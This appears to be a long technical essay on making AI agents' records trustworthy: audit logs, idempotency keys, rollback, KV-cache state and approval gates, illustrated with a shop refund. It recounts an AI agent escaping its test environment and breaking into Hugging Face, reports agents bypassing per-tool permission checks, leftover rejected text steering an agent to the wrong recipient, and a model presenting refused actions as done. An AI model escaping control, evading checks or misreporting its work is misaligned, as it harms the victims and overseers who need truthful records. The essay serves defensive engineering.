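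Of the fields removed from the records, the links between pieces of content mattered most for attribution. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the approval and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons of each rewrite. A team that can add only one thing to its logs should probably add the links.

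Links in an audit log show everything that was in the prompt when the model acted, but not which part caused the action. If the agent that issued the store credit had the customer's purchase history in its prompt as well as the courier's claim, the links would lead to both. An engineer could remove the courier's claim and rerun the step several times to see whether the agent still issues the credit. Even a clear result would not settle who is legally responsible for the credit.

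### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation shows how hard it can be to reconstruct events from incomplete logs.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. In its later timeline, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company more cautiously gave a figure of about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". The investigators had retrieved only some of the agent's logs, from an outside server that the agent had taken over, and had decoded most of its encrypted commands.

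The figure is consistent with the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

3,779 + 1,135 + 7,677 + 3,892 + 1,130 = 17,613.

However, the daily counts come from the same reconstruction, so they confirm that the arithmetic is right but not that the logs are complete. The figure is best read as the number of actions recovered, and the agent may have taken more.

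The investigators could compare the agent's logs of activity inside Hugging Face's systems with the platform's own records. For the earlier stage, on other companies' infrastructure, they depended much more on the logs they had recovered.

The volume was also a problem. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face calling reconstruction by hand "impractical". A person reviewing one action per minute would need about twelve days without a break. The company used language models to rebuild the timeline and decode the commands, which took hours instead of days. Language models therefore produced part of the account of what the agent did, and anyone who wants to check it needs the original logs.

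### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop a system or market it under their name) to keep the automatically generated logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (the organisations that use the system). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

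A July 2026 amendment delayed the Article 12 duties. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log, so a harness's record of its own behaviour could apparently satisfy it, even if nobody outside the company could check whether the record is complete. The article also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about the system. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logging was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

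Another draft standard, on the identity of AI agents, requires tamper-evident records, but its minimum list of fields omits details such as the recipient of an email. It therefore protects the integrity of records without ensuring that they are sufficient. Under similar rules, the shop's log could show that an agent had issued a refund but not the amount.

### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to explain a refund contains the customer's emails, purchases and perhaps address. Customers may ask the shop to delete this information, but deleting entries would break the hash chain.

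*aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by computing the chain from hashes of the sensitive text instead of the text itself. The system stores the text separately in encrypted form and erases it when the retention period ends. The chain still verifies after erasure, so the log keeps its integrity. It loses sufficiency, because an auditor can still see what was decided but can no longer read the email behind the decision.

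An ordinary hash doesn't fully hide short, predictable data. Someone who suspects that an entry concerns a certain phone number can hash that number and compare the results. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers, which prevents this unless the person has the key, and keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. They also want the harness to keep any part of a transcript that contributed to a lasting memory for as long as that memory exists, which could be years for a customer's preferences.

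The log entries take little space. They averaged 524 bytes in the test, so a run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day about half a terabyte. Full content takes far more space. Screenshots from an agent that operates a website could take hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes per 1,000 transfers, and a hash can't replace them if an auditor needs to see them. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the independent ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and was 2.78 times their size as the researchers stored it.

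To limit both drawbacks, Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed for the claim. For the claim that a manager approves every refund above $200, those would be the order number, amount, time and approval. The accountant investigating order 4471 would also need the customer's email, so the shop has to decide how long to keep each customer's email without knowing which refunds will be disputed.

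## What if an action cannot be undone, or a rollback is incomplete?

Even an unaltered log contains only what the shop's software managed to write. Suppose the server crashes after recording event 10 on order 4471, the payment request for $245, but before recording event 11, the provider's receipt. After the restart, the refund status is "payment requested", with $0 confirmed. The request may never have left the server, it may still be on its way, or the provider may have paid the customer and the confirmation got lost.

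The log is identical in all three cases, so replaying it can't show whether the customer has the money. The provider's ledger has to be the authoritative record of that fact.

### Three ways to recover order 4471

The table shows how much the customer ends up with under three methods of recovery.

| Recovery | If the provider never received the request | If the provider has already paid |
|---|---|---|
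| Ask the model what happened | $0 if it answers "paid", $245 if it answers "not paid" | $245 if it answers "paid", $490 if it answers "not paid" |
| Send a new payment request | $245 | $490 |
| Query the provider with the request's unique key | The provider finds nothing, and the harness resends the request with the same key: $245 | The provider finds the payment, and the harness records the receipt as event 11: $245 |

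Asking the model and retrying blindly can each result in the $245 being paid twice. The model has no evidence beyond the log, so its answer is a guess, even if it sounds certain.

The unique key is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the recipient carries it out at most once. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the result of the first one and moves no more money. Even if the original request is delayed, so that the query finds nothing and the harness resends it, the provider pays only once because both requests carry the same key.

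All of this depends on the provider cooperating. If it ignores keys, resending a request can cause a second payment. The shop would then have to wait, query the provider again, and pass the case to an employee if the answer was still unclear. Providers may keep keys for only a limited time, so a harness that restarts after several days should query before resending requests.

### Recording the intention first

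The harness can query the provider only if it still has the key after the crash, so it has to store the key in event 10 before sending the request. If it sent the request first, a crash in between could leave a payment with no log entry. When the harness records its intention first, the worst case is an entry for a payment that never happened, which it can discover by querying the provider.

Amazon's L3M uses this order too, but Eisenach and colleagues point out that it doesn't make outside services act exactly once, because the effect and the record of its result are still separate operations. If a crash comes between them, the provider has to reconcile the action or recognise a repeat of it.

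*Reconciliation* after a crash means listing every request without a receipt, looking each one up at the provider, and adding the missing events. If the provider can't search by key, the harness has to match payments by amount, order number and time, and two refunds of $125 to the same customer on the same day could be impossible to tell apart.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that resends an action after a crash only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it records the information it has and leaves the action for an audit or a correction.

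### Why code should generate the key

A model that writes its own payment requests might also write the key used to detect duplicates, and a repeated request with a new key would not be caught. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank that detected duplicate transfers by their reference number. The agent, running on Qwen3-32B, generated the number itself. When the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer, it generated a different number, and the bank accepted a second transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

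Although ten trials with one model is a small sample, the cause is clear. Duplicate detection assumes that a retry repeats the original request, but a model that composes the request again is unlikely to generate the same random number.

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, but did not build, is a second model that compares each request after a restore with a log of earlier ones. For the shop, this would let a model decide whether a payment is a repeat. Ordinary code can avoid the problem by computing the key from stored facts. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, use

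k = H(ν ∥ j ∥ tool),

where H is a hash function, ν identifies the stored approval, j is the number of the use, ∥ joins the pieces of text, and *tool* names the service. For order 4471, the inputs would be the approval in event 9, use 1 and the payment service. The harness gets the same key however often it restarts.

Developers might expect an agent framework's resume function to handle this for them. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks with fixed programs that called no model:

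- CrewAI's documentation promises that a restored run doesn't repeat completed work, but version 1.15.2 did repeat it.
- LangGraph 1.2.9 ran completed work once when a run paused for input and resumed, but repeated it after a crash.
- LlamaIndex Workflows openly tells developers to make any work before a pause safe to repeat.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks and coding assistants and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. A developer who moves a payment step from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate refunds, even without changing the step itself.

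### Staging outward actions

Keys prevent a second payment but not a mistaken first one. *Staging* gives the system more time to notice a mistake. The harness holds outward actions, such as payments and emails, in an *outbox* and applies file changes in a separate working copy. When the agent has finished, the harness checks all the changes and waiting actions together against fixed rules, then releases or cancels them.

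Checking tool calls together can catch problems that checking each one separately would miss. For example, an agent investigating a website failure may legitimately read a log containing a password, summarise the log and message a colleague. If the summary includes the password, the message leaks it, even though each step looks normal.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which included a harmful action such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, all 45 harmful actions went through. Cordon stopped every one before it took effect. Nine existing kinds of defence, each applied to five of the workflows, stopped 14 of the harmful actions and detected another 5 only afterwards.

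The 14 out of 45 is a total for nine defences, so it isn't the success rate of any one of them or of all nine together. The researchers designed both the workflows and Cordon, which makes a perfect score less impressive. But the staging didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary work. On a subset of one standard benchmark, the agent solved 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on a subset of another it solved 100% either way. With every action approved, the average time for the 45 workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

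Staging doesn't work when the next step needs the result of the action. For example, an agent can't use the customer's answer while it is still holding back the question. Like the shop's validator, the final check also finds only what its rules cover.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Some tasks have to affect the outside world before they are complete. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a more expensive one. The shop reserves the new jacket, charges the $15 difference and books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop has to deal with the reservation and the charge.

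Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such cases in *Sagas*, a 1987 paper on databases. A *saga* is a long piece of work divided into smaller transactions, each paired with a *compensating action* that counteracts it. When a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps it has completed, normally in reverse order. In the exchange, it would refund the $15 and then release the jacket.

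A compensating action is a new action that doesn't erase the old one, so the customer's card statement will show both the charge and the refund. The harness also needs to record each compensating action before running it and give it a key, because a crash during the clean-up could otherwise cause the $15 to be refunded twice.

Programmers have to write these actions for each kind of step, and some steps can't be reliably undone. If the shop pays $490 on order 4471, it can ask for $245 back, but the customer may refuse.

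### What none of these methods can repair

No key, outbox or saga can take back information that somebody has already read. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, a second email asking the recipient to delete it doesn't restore the first customer's privacy. The shop can change a password that an agent has published, but it can't undo what someone did with the password before the change. Deleting the last copy of a file can't be undone either. In all these cases, the only effective protection comes before the action.

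L3M lets an agent act without review if the runtime can undo the action or a human has limited its reach in advance. For any other action, the agent has to discuss the proposal with a second model, which may suggest a safer way to do the same work. If they find none, the system asks a human and shows the expected effect instead of a raw command. Some actions with limited reach still can't be undone. For example, Eisenach and colleagues note that rewinding an agent can't recall a web request that has left the computer.

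Agents that use live websites have a similar problem with submitted forms and sent messages. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a model predicts the result of a web action before the agent takes it. Because the model's prediction can be wrong, a harness shouldn't treat it as permission to act.

### Four places that a rollback has to restore

Even actions inside the shop's own systems are harder to undo than they look. Suppose the planner on another order starts arranging an exchange, and the manager rejects it. The harness then has to restore the four things Shah and Kathrotia list: the environment, the transcript, persistent memory and the inference server.

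| Place | What the rejected attempt can leave behind | What the harness has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Changed files, running programs, a reserved jacket | Restore the saved state and compensate for outside effects |
| Transcript | Turns that treat the exchange as agreed | Remove them or mark them as abandoned |
| Persistent memory | An entry that the customer accepts exchanges | Undo entries written since the checkpoint |
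| Inference server | Stored calculations based on the rejected turns | Discard or rebuild them |

Rewinding the conversation changes only the transcript. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on restoring agents' working environments, notes that the frameworks LangGraph and LangChain save an agent's logical state, but restoring that state can't undo what the agent's commands did to the operating system. Shah and Kathrotia report that the developers of another system, Crab, used checkpoints to restore local files and processes in cases where rewinding the chat had failed.

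Restoring files with version control isn't always enough either. Chen and colleagues scripted five failed tasks, rolled each one back, and used 15 trials to check whether work could continue.

| Method | Trials in which work could continue | Median differences left in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Git restore | 0 of 15 | 73 |
| Git reset | 0 of 15 | 73 |
| Git reset and clean | 12 of 15 | 0 |

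The two simpler Git commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed those files but didn't restore file permissions that one of the tasks had changed. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, compared with 22 for reset and clean. Cordon's whole test, including the failed step and the final check, took longer (179 milliseconds against 111) because it does more bookkeeping in advance.

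### Deleted text that still influences the model

The inference server is the easiest of the four places to forget. When a model reads a prompt, the server calculates numbers for each token, called keys and values, that the model uses to process later text. (These keys are unrelated to idempotency keys.) To save time, the server can store the keys and values in a *KV cache* and process only the new text at the next step. If the application deletes a rejected turn from its transcript but continues with the old cache, the model still uses the deleted turn.

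In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether this changes what an agent does. Their agent had to send a confidential report, and its instructions named the finance desk as the approved recipient. During a trial branch, the agent read text that named a different recipient. The application then rejected the branch, deleted it from the transcript, and told the agent to choose a recipient and send the report.

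The researchers ran this last step with a cache that still contained the rejected branch and with one they had rebuilt from the approved transcript. The new text sent to the model was the same in both cases and did not contain the wrong recipient's name, so only the cache could explain a difference in the results.

The experiment covered every combination of seven open-weight models, three ways of delivering the rejected text and three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 cases. The agent sent the report to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache.

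Two of the seven models failed in all nine of their cases, one failed in six cases, one failed in a single case, and three never failed. Seven of the 25 failures followed text that gave no order and only stated who the recipient was. When the researchers replaced only the wrong recipient's name in the cached text with filler of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared.

The researchers constructed all 63 cases, so the 25 failures are not an estimate of how often agents fail in use. The same 25 cases failed when they left the rejected text in the prompt. Keeping the old cache therefore had the same effect as never deleting the text, and the models that didn't fail were better at ignoring it.

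Telling the model to ignore rejected content only partly fixed the problem. Across the five models tested with this instruction, failures fell from 25 to 14 of 45 cases, and one model still failed in all nine of its cases. Nothing in the cache marks the text as rejected, so the model can't identify what to ignore.

Restoring the cache fixed every case. The server can rebuild it from the approved transcript, cut it back to the point before the branch, or load a copy saved at that point. Zhang and Yang estimate that rebuilding one session on a server shared by 64 customers would take about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds to clear every customer's cache. They extrapolated both figures from measurements on a single system.

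The problem arises only if the application continues with a stored session or cache after the rollback. It occurred with the standard way of reusing a cache in the Hugging Face Transformers library. It also occurred after LangGraph's rollback function had correctly restored the transcript, because that function doesn't control the cache. The automatic caches in the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang are not affected, since they reuse a calculation only if the text it was computed from is in the current request.

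When a commercial service hides its cache, nobody outside the company can check whether the server still uses the old cache after a rollback. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness record that this can't be checked. After a rollback, it should resend the whole prompt, either without the stored session or with a different beginning so that the server can't reuse the old cache.

### One approval, several payments

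Some state must survive a rollback, including the number of times an agent has used an approval. Event 9 on order 4471 records the manager's approval of one refund. If the harness rolls back to just after event 9, the approval looks unused again.

Single-use tokens don't prevent a duplicate refund. If the confirmation is lost, the agent can request the same refund again, and an issuer that records only tokens may create a new token for it. The same can happen if the planner passes the refund to a sub-agent that requests its own token.

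Xu and colleagues measured how often agents make such repeated requests. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of unclear outcome, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of runs:

| What the agent experienced | Runs with a repeated request |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

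Agents would repeat requests much less often in ordinary work, because every run was designed to have an unclear outcome. But when a confirmation is lost, an agent is more likely than not to send a second request. A system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request.

CapLease keeps one lasting record for each combination of an action and the user's confirmation, with a limit on its uses. The record changes from *issued* to *prepared* before the harness contacts the provider, and to *committed* after the receipt arrives. Only one worker can make the change to *prepared*. If the harness crashes between the two changes, it finds the record in the *prepared* state and retries with the same idempotency key. A sub-agent can only draw on its parent's remaining uses.

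Order 4471 has a limit of one refund. If any agent requested the same refund again, the harness would find the existing record.

Like the approval, the count has to be stored outside the prompt, where neither a rollback nor compaction can remove it. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether an approval token was genuine accepted a used token after a restore in both attempts, while a service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected used tokens every time.

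CapLease prevented all duplicate actions in the tests except when the provider ignored idempotency keys. The tests included 12,000 runs in which the researchers killed and restarted the software at various points. An ordinary server database with the same records and rules did equally well, so a shop doesn't need a special kind of token.

The system must also recognise equivalent requests that the model words differently. In a test with pairs of equivalent requests, 13.9% went undetected at first, and 0.9% after the researchers added rules for each tool. The shop would need such a rule for refunds, for example one that ignores the order in which the model lists the items.

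A single human approval can also trigger an action several times if several processes respond to it at once. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run simultaneously. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, and in the other four at least 93% did. When the processes resumed one after another, the action happened only once. Khan's fix requires each process to claim the approval in a shared database before acting, and only one claim can succeed.

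With an idempotency key, the provider would have paid only once. But the shop's records would still show several processes using a single approval, and an accountant checking them could not tell from the ledger that anything had gone wrong.

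## When, if ever, should a model be allowed to hold the record?

The shop's design for refunds now includes a validator, an event log, a key for each payment and a protected count of approvals. Together they keep the record of what the shop has paid out of any model's control, but they take work to build and maintain. Many agents do work where a mistake costs far less than $245, or where there is no ledger to check. Engineers disagree about how much a model should be allowed to write in those cases, and their positions fall roughly into four groups.

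### Four positions

On the *strict view*, a model may propose changes but never writes state. Salesforce, which sells software for building customer-service agents, supports this view partly because of audits. In a compliance review, a company may have to explain how it handled a particular loan, and it can't do that well if the steps vary from run to run. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks the account details, the amount and the transfer limit, and sets a variable if everything is in order. Until that variable is set, the software leaves the transfer tool off the model's list of tools, so the model can't call it. Salesforce warns designers never to let the model set the variable.

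The developer who blogs as jerednel makes a simpler case for strictness in long tasks. An agent's summaries gradually accumulate old assumptions, so the agent should rebuild its context each cycle from evidence the user can inspect. It can use memory to decide where to look, but should go by what the browser shows when the two conflict.

The *labelled view* lets models write lasting records as long as each entry is labelled with its source and the uses it may justify. Zhan and colleagues point out that memory lets an agent adapt to a user and reuse experience. A ban on model-written entries would give up those benefits, whereas in their test labels stopped the unauthorised actions without reducing success on authorised tasks. Only the label needs fixed values, so the entry itself can be ordinary prose.

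On the *model-centred view*, capable models manage their own context and notes well enough, and fixed structures become outdated as models improve. For example, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the resets had become "dead weight".

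Anthropic also reports that newer models take better notes. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town, and two of its 31 note files were almost identical. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and 10 organised files. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for compaction, while Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

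*Harness as a Language* (2026) goes further and proposes training models in very simple loops so that they learn to build their own tools and workflows. In its experiments, prompting a model in such a loop produced memory and self-improvement.

The *graduated view* ties permission to how easily someone can undo an action, how much is at stake and how much effort a check would take. Anthropic's article also supports this view. It recommends reversibility as a criterion and suggests that the user confirm actions that are hard to reverse. In *Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026), agents investigate, write and test the work, then a person reviews the evidence and decides whether to release it.

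### A refund, where a ledger exists

The provider's ledger settles how much the shop has paid, and querying it takes only a moment. The labelled and graduated views therefore lead to much the same design as the strict one. The next session can use an entry labelled as the agent's own report as a reminder to query the ledger, but the entry isn't enough to justify a payment, and the shop may never recover $245 paid by mistake.

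A supporter of the model-centred view could reply that a good model will check the ledger anyway. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how far an agent will act on its task's state when nothing forces it to. In their simulated procurement projects, a user asks for steps such as choosing a vendor, often out of order, and cancels one partway through. The user also mentions finished steps again, and the agent must not repeat them. An episode counts as a success only if the agent handles every step correctly. The table shows results for ten-step projects, where each figure is based on 128 episodes.

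| How the state reaches the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, both models often repeated a step marked as done on the checklist in front of them. Part of the gap between the last two rows comes from strict scoring, which penalises an agent for citing a work-order code even when it refuses the work.

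One result favours the model-centred view. Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 70% of episodes when it kept its own list, which nobody checked, and in fewer when it had the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing the state down influences a model more than reading it. But in each of two sets of 128 episodes with its own list, the model still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times. If the steps were refunds, each repeat would issue a second payment.

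### A literature review, where no ledger settles the answer

Suppose the shop's owner wants to know whether a shorter return period reduces sales, and asks an agent to review 40 published studies. No database contains the answer, and two careful experts might disagree about it. Even so, the harness can keep an authoritative record of much of the work:

- *Sources.* The harness saves a copy of each study, with its address and the date. If code builds the bibliography from these files, an invented study can't enter it.
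- *Search and reading.* The harness logs every query and every file the agent opens. The owner can then see which of the 40 studies the agent read, whatever its report claims.
- *Quotations.* Code looks for the exact words in the saved copy and rejects a quotation that isn't there.
- *Figures.* Each number links to a passage. Code can confirm that "4%" appears in it, but not that it refers to lost sales rather than returned goods.
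- *Edit history.* Version control keeps every draft, so a rewritten conclusion doesn't erase the earlier one.

The model still judges which studies are comparable, how much weight each deserves and what they show together. A strict schema could distort this judgement. If the schema allowed only "sales rose", "sales fell" or "no change" as a study's result, the model would have to pick one for a study in which clothing sales fell and electronics sales rose.

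The labelled view works best here. The system can store the conclusion as one model's dated assessment of 40 named studies. A later agent may cite it but may not change the return policy because of it. If a second run reaches the opposite conclusion, no check can determine which is right, and the owner has to read the studies on which the two runs differ.

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, also provides some evidence on whether a model should manage its own context during this kind of work. An agent answered 90 questions about US federal finances by searching a large document collection. Either the harness triggered a summary of the history when the context was 80% full, or the model chose when to summarise and which part.

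With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of the questions correctly when it managed its own context, compared with 21% when the harness managed it. The advantage shrank as the limit rose. Claude Opus 5.5 summarised in only 4% of tasks across the study's two benchmarks, and did worse than under the harness until the limit was large. The researchers had told the models to wait until the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first summarised at 29% of a 128,000-token limit instead of about 84%, and at that limit and above it scored about 8 points lower than under the harness.

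These questions have definite answers, so the results don't show how well a model weighs conflicting studies. But the arrangement suits a review because the harness archives the original text behind every summary. The model decides what it currently sees but can't replace the archived text. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive after 19% of its summaries.

### A coding job, where tests cover part of the work

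Suppose an agent spends two days adding customer accounts to the shop's website. The model-centred view suits this task because most of the progress is in files that the agent can reread. Salle and colleagues found no compaction method that consistently beat a model's own summaries on such work, although the summaries lost rules that existed only in the conversation.

*What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes pi, a coding agent with no built-in to-do list. In Zechner's experience, to-do lists confuse models because they add state that the model has to update. For tasks that need tracking, he recommends a checklist in an ordinary file, which the user can see and edit.

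That file is still a record that the model writes. His sample list has a ticked box next to "Implement user authentication", and the model in a later session would probably take the tick as proof that customers can log in. The harness could instead tick a box only after the matching tests pass, and mark untested items as "reported done by the agent". Another item, "Write API documentation", may never have a test that shows whether the text is any good, so an engineer has to read it.

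The sample list also includes "Add database migrations", which shows why reversibility matters. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database. If the agent writes one, anyone can delete the file, but running it on the live customer database may destroy data. Under the graduated view, the agent could write the script freely but would need an engineer's approval to run it.

Zechner calls most permission checks in coding agents "security theater" because an agent that can write and run code can get around them. His criticism holds for checks inside individual tools, which agents bypassed in the experiments by Li and colleagues. That is a reason to enforce permissions outside the tools, since an agent without the password for the live database can't run the migration, whatever code it writes.

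### Do better models remove the need?

Better models remove the need for some safeguards. In the procurement test, reasoning alone raised Qwen3-235B's success rate with the plain transcript from 38% to 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 episodes from the transcript alone when the instructions stated that each step happens only once. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to reproduce what another model achieved with a harness, and large enough ones matched and then exceeded that performance.

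Elaborate harnesses also seem to add little to the success of strong models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares two coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.5. One has about 100 lines of code and solved 76.8% of the tasks, while the much larger OpenHands solved 77.6%. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found that a minimalist harness outperformed Claude Code on research tasks when both used the same frontier model.

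Other results suggest the opposite. An agent built by the company LangChain improved from 52.8 to 66.5 on a benchmark of terminal tasks without a change of model, according to a slide from UT Austin's *Coding Agent Fundamentals*. The new harness required a verification pass before the agent could declare itself finished, but LangChain made several other changes at the same time, so it is unknown how much that pass helped. *AutoMem* (2026) found that a well-organised external memory helped more than a larger model in long games.

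Newer models can even be worse than older ones at a particular job. The blog post *Better Models Worse Tools* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 made a tool-use error about 20% of the time when the post's author continued one user's session. Strictly enforcing the tool format eliminated the error in the author's runs.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) objects that the problem is structural. If the task is to fetch and summarise eight web pages, a three-line loop is guaranteed to visit all eight, while a model directing the steps will only probably do so. High reliability per step doesn't fully answer this objection, because a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, completes 200 steps without a mistake in about 82% of runs (0.999²⁰⁰).

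However reliable models become, they can't work out whether the provider paid before a confirmation got lost. The shop may also still have to convince an accountant or a court, and neither can be expected to accept the agent's own word. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, notes that benchmarks don't measure the safety functions that companies require. The near-equal scores of small and large harnesses are therefore weak evidence about whether a refund needs a gate.

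### Can the important state fit in a schema?

For order 4471, the state that matters fits in a few fields: the items, the amount paid and the approval. Airline rules also depend on a few fields. When Zhang and colleagues put a gate based on the airline policy in front of Qwen3-235B on tau2-bench, its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, whose attempted actions rarely violated the policy.

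The same approach failed on PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act on an earlier intention. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when it was just shown the record and 70–72% with a gate. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with the plain transcript and 55% with a gate that enforced another model call's judgement of what was due. Most of the choices this gate refused were correct.

Useful notes may also cover things that no designer anticipated. Opus 4.6 recorded in its Pokémon notes that entering a maze at a different position leads to a different exit, and nobody would have created a field for that in advance.

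A system can use both forms. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) turns control steps that recur across tasks into code and leaves decisions about meaning to the model. At the shop, a note that a customer seems anxious about a delayed parcel can stay in prose, while anything that can trigger a payment needs a field.

### What strict gates cost

The checks themselves take almost no time. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.10 milliseconds for a version check in a PostgreSQL database and 0.19 milliseconds for a check of specific safety conditions. Santos Filho estimates that ESAA's required format adds 200–500 tokens to each model call. Human approval and retries after a refusal take longer.

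Blocking safe actions may be a bigger problem. Zheng and colleagues changed a record after an agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. Some changes made the agent's action unsafe, such as a failed validation of the data it was about to release. Others were harmless, such as a new audit entry. The version check and the condition check both stopped all the unsafe writes in the main test, but the version check also blocked 80% of the actions affected by harmless changes, while the condition check blocked none of them.

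A version check blocks an action after any change to the record, so the 80% depends on the mix of changes in the test and doesn't predict how often a shop would see false refusals. The condition check can miss hazards that its written conditions don't cover. The researchers added five such hazards, and all five got through. A version check doesn't have this gap for changes to the record itself, because it doesn't rely on written conditions.

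Restricted tools can cost more than either check. Amazon's L3M solved about a third fewer benchmark tasks without its command line.

After an action is refused, the model's reply can still present it as done. In the procurement test, Qwen3.6-35B replied as if it had done the work after 70 of 86 refused actions. The gate had kept the record correct, but the reply would have misled the user. When the harness reported each refusal to the model within the same turn, none of the 89 refusals led to such a reply.

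Figures on engineering effort are scarce. *Atomix* (2026), a system that lets agents' tool calls take effect as transactions, needs 17 lines of code to connect each tool. That doesn't include the time people spend agreeing on rules and updating them, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of that time. No study seems to compare the full cost of a gate with the losses it prevented.

The shop can make its own estimate. A gate is worth its running costs if

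pL > qC + r,

where p is the share of proposals that it rightly stops, L the average loss each would have caused, q the share that it wrongly stops, C the cost of sorting out a wrong refusal, and r the cost of running the check once. Suppose the gate rightly stops 1 refund in 200, each with an average loss of $100, and wrongly stops 1 in 50, each of which takes $5 of staff time to fix. It then saves 50 cents and costs 10 cents per refund, ignoring r. With 10,000 refunds a year, the shop could spend up to $4,000 annually on building and maintaining the gate. With 500 refunds it could spend only $200, which would hardly pay for more than a few simple rules.

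### Does authority merely move to whoever writes the rules?

To a large extent it does. Whoever enters the limit in the bank-transfer script decides which transfers go through, and a mistake there affects every customer.

A model may also have written the rules that a gate enforces. In the procurement test, the agent's own model extracted the gate's list of steps and dependencies from the user's instructions, and another call to the same model matched each request to a step. The gate therefore depended on two model-written inputs, even though it never let the agent mark a step as done. In the main tests with Qwen3-235B, agents behind the gate left out 68 required steps, and the gate had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. When a different model reworded the user's requests, success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, while success with the plain transcript didn't fall.

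Rules, like tests, still have an advantage over a model's running account of a task because people can inspect and correct them. That advantage disappears if a model writes the rules and nobody reviews them, so the shop should name the person who approves changes to its rules. It should also let staff override a wrong refusal and record why. The gate in the procurement test had no such override.

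### A decision procedure

Before an agent starts using a new kind of record, its designers can go through four steps:

1. *Name the record.* "The state of the order" is too vague. "The amount refunded on order 4471, when an agent considers another payment" identifies both the fact and the step that relies on it.
2. *Name its writer.* If code copies a model's sentence into a database, the writer is still the model.
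3. *Name the check that could overturn it.* The check needs evidence that the writer didn't produce. The designers should also enter a wrong record on purpose and confirm that the check catches it.
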